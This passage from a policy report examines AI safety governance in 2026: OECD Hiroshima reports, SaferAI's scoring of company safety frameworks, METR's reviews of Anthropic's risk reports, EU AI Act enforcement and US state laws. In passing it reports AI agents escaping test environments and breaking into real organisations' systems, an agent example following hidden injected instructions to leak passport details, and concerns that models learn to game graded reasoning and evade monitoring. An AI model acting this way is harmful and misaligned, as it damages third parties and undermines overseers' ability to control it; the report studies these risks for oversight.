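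A ticked box is only the organisation's own claim. An organisation that paid a consultant for an afternoon of testing could tick the same box as one that gave 100 experts access for months. The tick-boxes therefore make it easier to compare whether organisations have a practice than how well they carry it out.

Comparison with the 2025 reports is also imperfect. The seven sections are the same, but some of the questions within them have changed, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which has published a guide for organisations new to the framework.

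### Who reported in 2026

When the new version was launched, the ministry counted 57 organisations that had pledged to use it. Only about 20 of those the OECD named had done so by late November. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not. They can still report, because the OECD accepts reports throughout the year. The OECD first encouraged organisations to report by 1 September to be included in its next analysis, but the date is now 15 January 2027.

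The OECD has published some early findings from the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. France, which held the G7 presidency, supplied nine of these reports, after none in 2025. Seven came from Japan, six from the United States and four from Canada. Four more organisations had reported by late November, bringing the total to 35. No organisation listed under Italy or the United Kingdom, both G7 members, has reported in either year.

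At least 15 of the 25 organisations from 2025 reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many of the newcomers use AI to provide another service. They include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and the French freelancing platform Malt. Their reports could help other companies that buy AI systems and have to make them safe for their customers. A large group of such reports also makes averages harder to compare between years, because a practice may seem to have become less common when only the mix of organisations has changed.

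### What the reports show about agents

Twenty-six of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, examines what these 26 wrote about managing the risks.

| Reported practice | Organisations | Share of the 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific ways to identify risks from agents' abilities | 20 | 77% |
| An account of how risk management covers agents throughout their life cycle | 16 | 62% |
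| Risk assessments of the whole system around the model | 8 | 31% |

The last row is the most worrying. An assessment of the whole system covers the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the other systems it connects to and the work it supports. These often determine how much damage an agent can do. In the earlier example of the travel firm's booking agent, testing the model without its email tool could have shown that it sometimes followed hidden instructions, but not that it would send passport details to a stranger.

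Organisations that assess the whole system use several methods, such as mapping how an attacker could exploit the connections between its parts. Small organisations can also do this kind of assessment. One with fewer than ten employees examines which tools and connections each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action".

These shares give only a rough idea of how well organisations manage agents. An organisation may assess the whole system without mentioning it, or mention an assessment after doing very little. The table also counts each of the 26 organisations once, although some have a handful of agents for internal research and others have built agents into thousands of product releases. The 31% could therefore understate how well most users of agents are protected if the eight include all the largest providers, or overstate it if they are mostly small firms.

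### Does flexibility have to weaken comparison?

The usual argument for open questions is that they let very different organisations take part. A school has no model parameters to protect, and a consultancy may have trained no models. If the OECD had required both to fill in a form written for OpenAI, they would have left most of it blank or not taken part. The Japanese edition of the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2025) presents the freedom to answer in different ways as a strength. Companies that sell to other businesses can write for specialists, while those that sell to the public can explain things simply. According to the handbook, an honest account of the present situation matters more than a complete one.

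Open-ended questions make the reports hard to compare, which eventually reduces the reward for taking part. A company with unusually good safeguards gains little from a report if customers cannot distinguish it from a competitor's vaguer one. Bogen and colleagues suggest that this may discourage the strongest companies. Some participants may prefer open-ended questions because a stricter format could expose gaps in their practices.

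However, open questions can also discourage organisations from taking part. People told Bogen and colleagues that the open format took time because staff had to decide what to include, how to measure it and how to present it. Small firms in particular may lack the staff and policy knowledge for this. A tick-box takes seconds to complete and shows newcomers what kind of answer the OECD expects.

The 2026 figures fit this view, because more organisations reported after the OECD made the questionnaire more structured. The figures are weak evidence, since the French government was promoting the framework at the same time and the OECD had collected pledges in advance. But they suggest that moderate structure did not drive organisations away.

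Separate questions for developers and deployers would remove much of the remaining conflict. The OECD could require every model developer to answer a few factual questions in the same form, such as who tested its latest model, who has the authority to stop a release, and whether each safeguard is in use, on trial or planned. It could leave the rest open. Bogen and colleagues similarly recommend minimum expectations for reports and a lighter questionnaire for organisations with less capacity. They also want readers to be able to filter reports by type and size of organisation. In late November 2026, the OECD offered searches by keyword, country and reporting period, so a hospital looking for reports from other deployers would have had to pick them out itself.

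### The objection to ranking

The Tokyo researchers suggested ranking or scoring the reports, but met with objections. A single ranking would be seriously flawed because it would place Fayston Preparatory School on the same scale as Microsoft. It would also reward companies for writing well, since the reports contain few results to score.

More importantly, a ranking could penalize honesty. Suppose Tern's developer admits that it has not yet tested its model for harmful manipulation, while a competitor that also hasn't tested its model writes that it "takes manipulation seriously". A scorer might give the competitor more points. The next year, Tern's developer would probably copy the competitor's wording, and readers would no longer learn whether it had tested the model.

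These objections apply much less to comparing similar organisations on particular facts. A table showing which model developers had used outside testers would not need an overall score, and a company could improve its entry only by hiring such testers or by lying. Outside groups already score the leading developers' safety frameworks without asking their permission, so companies that refuse any comparison within the Hiroshima framework will still be compared elsewhere.

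### The case for verification

Factual questions would make false answers easier to identify, but someone would still have to look for them. At present, a company that exaggerates in its report risks little unless a journalist, a competitor or an employee exposes it.

Recent incidents suggest that self-reporting is not enough. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines cases in which agents broke out of test environments or attacked other companies. Although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, the public learned of these cases from independent researchers, AI companies, breached businesses and government evaluators. Voluntary disclosure has value, since some developers came forward themselves, but outsiders also found things that no company had announced.

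Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations state which parts of their reports an independent party has checked, who did it, when, and what they found. They do not ask the OECD to audit every report. With this information, a hospital could give more weight to a checked claim about security than to an unchecked one about company culture. Disclosing it would be fairly cheap for large developers that already pay for outside evaluations or security certificates. A firm with eight employees could leave most of its claims unchecked, as long as readers could see that they were unchecked.

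Organisations could go further and have an auditor check a random sample of their answers. Suppose four of the 39 answers in a report are false. An auditor who picked ten at random and asked for evidence would have this chance of choosing at least one of the four:

1 − (29 × 28 × 27 × 26) ÷ (39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 71%

The auditor would need to examine only about a quarter of the report, and the company could not know in advance which quarter. The check would work only for answers specific enough to be false, such as "more than 100 outside testers." An auditor could do very little with a promise to take safety seriously.

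## Outside assessments of company frameworks

An auditor could confirm every answer in a company's Hiroshima report without learning whether its plans for managing risk are good. People who assess company safety frameworks have to ask separately whether the company promises enough, whether it does what it promised, and whether doing so reduces harm. For example, the developer of Tern, the hypothetical language model from the earlier sections, might write an excellent framework and ignore it, or follow a weak one exactly.

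Researchers know most about what companies promise in their frameworks, because the promises are public. Most of the evidence about what companies do comes from the companies themselves and a few outside reviewers.

### Scoring 12 frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks that signatories of the Seoul commitments had published. It used 65 criteria, such as whether a company defines how much risk it will accept and whether it has a committee to manage risk. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 25% means the company has partly addressed the point but gives few details, and 75% means it has addressed the point well. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earned a lower score than a firm commitment such as "we will".

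The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four dimensions that count equally toward the overall score. Anthropic's overall score, for example, is about 34%, the average of its dimension scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
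| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
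| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| **Peer ceiling** | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it copied the best provision any of the 12 companies had for each criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria, weighted equally, and one company scored 75% and 0% while another scored 0% and 50%. Their averages would be 37.5% and 25%. The ceiling uses the better score on each criterion, so it would be (75% + 50%) ÷ 2 = 62.5%.

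The real ceiling of 54% is three times the median, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from each other. The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points, and narrowest in risk analysis, at 22. Banks and nuclear plants have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so in governance AI companies mostly need to adopt what already exists. In risk analysis, even the best provisions are weak, possibly because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

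The ceiling probably makes improvement look somewhat easier than it is. If the researchers scored a few provisions too generously, taking the highest of 12 scores would tend to select those mistakes. A practice that works at one company may also not work at another. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leading developers. Such a company can easily make ambitious promises if its models are unlikely to become dangerous enough for the promises to apply.

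### The weakest promises

Almost no company promised to look for kinds of risk that were not already on its list. Nine of the 12 scored 0% on this, and the other three scored at most 10%. OpenAI had done better in an early version of its framework, where it set up a team effort to find new categories of risk and admitted that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Several described outcomes they wanted to avoid. xAI, for instance, named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither gave a probability, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would release a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing such harm, or only one with a one-in-a-million chance.

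Companies were also vague about how well their safeguards had to work. None set a measurable target for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. For loss of control, most described research they hoped to do, and their measures received a median score of 6%. Bogen and colleagues also found few numbers in the Hiroshima reports.

The companies' promises on independent oversight were uneven. Only Anthropic described an executive responsible for risk in any detail, only OpenAI and Naver gave a board committee a clear role, and seven companies did not mention internal audit. All 12 scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. Companies did better on who decides whether a release may go ahead, with ten scoring at least 50%. But the final decision usually lay with senior executives, who also have commercial reasons to release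 the model.

Some companies also measured risk against what their competitors were doing. Anthropic's framework allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival had developed similar capabilities without them, because it would then be adding little risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act. This reasoning is sound for one company, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. The Frontier Model Forum, however, has argued that fixed limits could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

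### How much the scores can tell

SaferAI's benchmark is based mainly on the framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the scoring. A low score may therefore mean only that a company disagrees with SaferAI about how to manage risk. Stelling and colleagues reply that the benchmark draws on established practice in other industries, and that experts in a separate survey broadly supported many of the criteria. They also published a reason for each of the 780 scores, with quotations, so a company that thinks a score is unfair can dispute the passage behind it.

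The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company. G42 came third, and its provisions raise the peer ceiling. It scored 90% for its management risk committee, while the next-best company scored 25%. The high score may be fair, since G42 names the committee's members, but someone outside SaferAI should have scored that framework.

Another objection is that practices from aviation and nuclear power may not suit AI, because developers lack those industries' long records of failures. Stelling and colleagues accept that their benchmark is aspirational and that low scores are natural in a young field. This is a good reason not to treat 34% as a failing score. It is a weaker excuse for low scores on governance, because a company can appoint an internal auditor without any breakthrough in measuring risk.

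The most serious limitation is that the researchers scored only the framework documents, partly to be fair to small companies, which publish far less research and model documentation than large ones. As a result, a company with good private practices but a short framework would score badly, and one that broke detailed promises could score well. The scores also do not measure quality, so a developer could earn credit for a clear capability threshold set so high that no model would ever reach it.

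Small differences between companies' total scores mean little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising a company's score on one criterion from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 percentage points to its total. Three such increases for OpenAI would put it ahead of Anthropic.

Results also depend on what the assessors measure. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, which Stelling and colleagues attribute to Meta's more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers safety research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

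*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford study by Stelling, Yang and colleagues, uses a different benchmark, the EU Code. It collects quotations relevant to the Code's safety and security measures and lists the measures with fewer than three. This comparison is useful because a company can hardly call a measure impractical if several competitors say they already follow it. A shortage of quotations is harder to interpret, since companies may do things they do not write about. The study is not fully independent of SaferAI's work, because Lily Stelling and Siméon Campos contributed to both.

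The Future of Life Institute published more recent grades in its July 2026 index, which covers companies' wider conduct as well as their frameworks. According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Since the previous edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

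Anthropic and OpenAI therefore lead under two different methods, so their positions are less likely to result only from SaferAI's criteria. But both methods give credit for transparency, so a careful but secretive company could score badly on both. Mistral's last place is striking because it signed the EU Code, which requires a detailed framework. The AI Office receives that framework in full, whereas outside graders may see only a summary.

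### Promises that changed

Two companies rewrote their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them. Both versions were public, so Stelling and colleagues could compare the wording.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards | "May" give outside red teams fuller versions of its publications |
| xAI | Committed to notifying law enforcement immediately | "May" notify law enforcement |
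| Google DeepMind | Set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Compares the speed with "historical rates", without a number |
| Google DeepMind | Named three internal councils with a role in oversight | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Had no rule about competitors | May consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models |

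Some of these changes may be harmless. A company might drop a number because it has learned that nobody can measure it reliably, or simplify a document while tightening its internal rules. But neither company published a clear justification, so outsiders could not tell whether it had reasons like these or just wanted more freedom.

The timing of changes to a framework can also raise suspicion. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

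Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, after SaferAI finished scoring. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic explained its reasons at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy, listed this change among signs that the company was becoming less cautious. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly precautions the company had taken, including strict filters against biological misuse.

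An explanation lets outsiders judge the reasons for a change, but it does not restore the promise. The pause commitment would have mattered most when keeping it was expensive, which is also when a company has the strongest motive to rewrite its framework. Companies could reduce that motive by delaying any weaker rule until after the next major release. Tern's developer could then lower its standards for a later model, but not for the one it was about to sell.

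### Known departures from the frameworks

Some signatories of the Seoul commitments broke their simplest promise, which was to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues name six, including Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Zhipu, now Z.AI, has since published the open-weight framework it wrote with Concordia AI.

xAI did publish a framework, in which it committed to sharing evaluation results. It then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Outsiders could spot this because the missing document was supposed to be public. They would have had much more trouble finding out whether xAI had skipped the tests.

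A lapse at Anthropic is known because the company reported it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on these contractor chats. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with the filters, until April 2026. Whether this broke Anthropic's framework depends on whether its promises covered contractors as well as the public. Either way, someone reading about the filters would reasonably have assumed they were on.

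The disclosure was part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a document of more than 180 pages in which the company argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several other problems that Anthropic admitted in its report. In one case, AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic had also repeatedly exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. This could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, making that reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions.

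The number of known lapses is a poor way to compare companies, because those that publish the most about themselves, such as Anthropic, also reveal the most lapses.

Companies can find problems while preparing for outside scrutiny. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some relevant records. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting records to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In all four cases, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

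### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has examined the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports to judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion about risk, sometimes with access to non-public information. This goes further than grading documents. A compliance audit would cover narrower questions, such as whether staff ran every test the framework required.

| Published in 2026 | Topic and Anthropic report | METR's view of the risk | METR's main criticism |
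|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research, February report | Agreed that it was very low | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| October | Misalignment, August report | Best guess was to agree that it was low | The report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| November | Automated research, August report | Agreed that it was low | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

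The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend and causes a catastrophe. The reviewers thought the risk in July 2026 was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They also doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and examples withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

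How long a risk stays low depends partly on why it is low. If Anthropic's models were safe in July mostly because their capabilities were limited, rather than because their safeguards were strong, the safeguards would need to improve before the models became more capable. Anthropic has released several more capable models since then, and each makes the July result less reassuring.

In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and limited choice of answers, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, for instance, one such mistake would change the result by five percentage points. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up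 research dangerously before it could fully automate research.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but the report did not show that it was correct, and METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Some of this evidence appeared only after the model's release, so it could not have justified the decision to release the model.

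The disagreement in November concerned the framework more directly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The episode shows how much discretion a company has in deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, even after the threshold is fixed.

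METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The assessment examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate outside their developer's control. A common assessment makes it harder for one company to look safe by choosing its own questions. Participation was voluntary, however, so a developer with more to hide could have stayed away.

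### Access and independence

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to remove passages or block publication. It did neither. The reviewers made small edits after hearing the company's comments but kept all their conclusions. Even an unused veto can influence reviewers, though, because they may avoid criticism they expect the company to block.

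Anthropic has since offered better terms. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), describes an arrangement, announced on 15 October, that gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Under the arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

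A company can still remove confidential details from an outside assessment. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern, and Anthropic let METR say that the cuts were important and describe the kinds of evidence removed. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, which is difficult here because METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

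Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot act as a bank supervisor does, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would usually have to step aside.

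METR's published criticism suggests that these ties have not silenced it. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, found a counting error and disagreed about a threshold. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. METR can tell the public that an argument is weak, but it cannot delay a release. A government could provide that power and could also read evidence that the public cannot see. The EU Code already requires companies to include available reports from outside evaluators in the Model Report, so the AI Office could ask for the unredacted versions.

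More access would not solve every problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that talk of "auditing" safety is premature when companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model can do well on behavioural tests because its training taught it to pass them. Financial auditors can rely on accounting rules that thousands of firms share, whereas METR has had to judge a long argument that one company designed for itself. Publishing more of the evidence would let other researchers challenge these judgements and help develop common standards.

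### Do the frameworks reduce harm?

A company could write a strong framework, follow it perfectly and still prevent few disasters if its tests missed the real dangers or its safeguards did not work. Bengio and colleagues concluded in 2026 that there was limited evidence of how well risk management practices work in the real world. The SaferAI scores cannot provide this evidence because they do not measure harm.

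One difficulty is that the frameworks mostly concern rare events. Suppose that each of 12 developers has a 2% yearly chance of causing a disaster without a framework, and that following one cuts this to 1%. If the risks are independent, the chance of five years without any disaster is:

- without frameworks: 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 30%
- with frameworks: 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55%

Five years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the frameworks had halved the risk, since such a record would be fairly common without them. At the 2% rate, the chance of no disaster at any of the 12 companies would fall below 5% only after more than 12 years. By then, the models and frameworks would have changed many times.

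Comparing companies would not help much either. Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest scores in the SaferAI study, and their agents broke into other organisations' systems in some of the best-known incidents of 2026. The frameworks need not be the cause, since these companies also have some of the most capable models, test them on difficult hacking tasks and have disclosed incidents that others might have kept quiet. A researcher would have to separate the effect of the framework from the effects of these differences, with only a dozen or so companies to compare.

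It is also hard to know what a company would have done without a framework. If Tern's developer postpones a release for two months to improve its filters, the framework may have caused the delay, or the engineers may have wanted better filters anyway. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training after the 2026 incidents to improve safety. Developers do sometimes slow down for safety, then, but these two seem to have been reacting to accidents, whereas the frameworks are meant to make developers act before accidents happen.

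Researchers can get better evidence about individual safeguards. A developer could introduce a new filter for a random half of its users a few weeks before the others, then compare how often dangerous answers reach each group. It would be wrong to remove an existing protection against biological weapons for such an experiment, but developers can introduce a new one in stages. Anthropic could also use its lapse to check how often the 133 million unfiltered conversations contained material that the filters would have blocked. The result might not apply to the public, because contractors probably use the models differently.

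Companies could provide evidence about their frameworks as a whole by recording the decisions that the frameworks changed. Before each major assessment, Tern's developer could write down what it planned to release, when, and with which safeguards. Afterwards it could publish what it did and which test result or rule had changed its plans. If a framework changed no decisions in several years, either the company's plans were already very cautious or the framework was having little effect. Reports on near misses would also show which safeguards stopped a problem and which had already failed.

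## How voluntary frameworks gain force and fit together

A company that breaks or rewrites a purely voluntary framework usually risks only criticism. The risk grows when a law refers to the framework, when a regulator accepts it as evidence, or when a customer writes it into a contract. General laws can also apply. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements in securities filings. A developer that advertised an outside test it had never commissioned could face legal action even in a state with no AI law.

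### What signing the EU Code achieves

Until European standards are ready, the AI Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that the EU Code is adequate for this purpose. But by the Code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. On copyright, national courts and the EU's Court of Justice have final authority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

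A harmonised European standard would have a stronger effect, because a provider that meets such a standard is presumed under the Act to comply with the duties the standard covers.

Suppose the developer of Tern, the hypothetical language model, signs the Code and runs every test it calls for. The AI Office later decides that the tests missed an obvious danger. The developer can point to the Code, but the Office can still find a breach of the Act. A rival that had not signed would first have to explain its whole method and show that the method was adequate.

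Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act supports the expectation of smaller fines, because it requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

About 26 companies were among the first to sign (Kroet, 2025). Many signatories are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how widely the safety chapter applies. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list.

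Meta's Joel Kaplan said the Code created "legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). The Code is more detailed. For example, the Act requires providers to evaluate their models, while the Code also specifies how long testers should normally have and who counts as independent. But Meta still has to comply with the Act, and without the Code it has to work out for itself what an adequate evaluation is.

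### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office exercises them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the four main powers by article.

| Article of the AI Act | Power | What it could mean for Tern |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The developer hands over its test results |
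| 92 | Evaluate a model | Experts working for the Office test Tern themselves |
| 93 | Order corrective measures | The developer adds a safeguard, restricts Tern or withdraws it |
| 101 | Impose fines | The developer pays for a breach, or for giving misleading answers |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover.

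The Office began with its mildest power, requesting information. It sent requests to dozens of companies on 24 August, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Office now expects providers to have worked out which category their models fall into and to have their documents ready.

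The Commission then sharpened its public tone. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

The AI Act's scientific panel, appointed in June, contributed questions to the requests that OpenAI and Anthropic received about break-ins by their agents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to explain how they had changed their risk assessments and security since the break-ins. Uuk notes that the Commission also wanted information on reports that new models are harder to monitor.

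These requests could settle how far the Act reaches. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think this puts test incidents beyond the AI Office's reach. A good counterargument is that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The exemption is also hard to apply to a released model, and one of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face incident had already been released.

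If the lawyers are right, the Office could do little about a model that escapes before its release, when developers test it with the fewest safeguards. The EU would need to amend the Act or rely on ordinary laws against hacking.

The Office also accepts reports from outsiders. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach, people who work with providers can report one confidentially, and firms that build on a model can complain about its developer. In the earlier example of the patient chatbot, the software firm could complain if Tern's developer refused to explain the model's limitations. The Office needs this help because it has so few staff. But a complaint is useful only if someone investigates it. The civil society letter that Uuk describes urges the EU to be ready to go beyond asking questions and to evaluate models, remove them from the market and impose fines.

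### American states turn company promises into duties

California, New York and Illinois have taken a different approach. They require large developers to write their own safety frameworks and publish them.

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses, how it protects its models' parameters, and how it takes national and international standards into account. It must then follow the framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

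The Seoul commitments were voluntary, but in California a developer that skips a test promised in its safety framework may be breaking the law. California also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That rule addresses a problem Stelling and colleagues found in 2025, when xAI and Google DeepMind weakened the wording of their frameworks without a clear public justification.

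| Law | In force from | Notable requirement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
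| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Independent audit every year, from 2028 | — |

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, which outsiders have rarely been able to do.

The main weakness of the California model is that companies write the rules they must follow. A vague promise is hard to break, so lawyers have a reason to replace "we will test every model" with "we may test models where appropriate". Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the legal document. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 limits companies' discretion by listing topics every framework must address,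 but it sets no minimum level of safety for most of them.

The fines are small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million. A lawsuit by the attorney general could do more damage than the fine, because it would publicly establish that a company had not followed its own safety rules.

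The laws also differ from the EU's in whom they cover and what they count as an incident. Tern took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the AI Act presumes it carries systemic risk, but the model is below California's threshold. The EU Code treats theft of a model's parameters as a reportable incident in itself, while California counts it as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that used California's definition everywhere could therefore miss the EU deadline for reporting a theft.

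### Promises made to governments

The US federal government has preferred agreements with companies to regulation, and the vice president praised this approach when the White House presented its accord on 29 September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the accord. Its four-point plan focuses on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) and also covers oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

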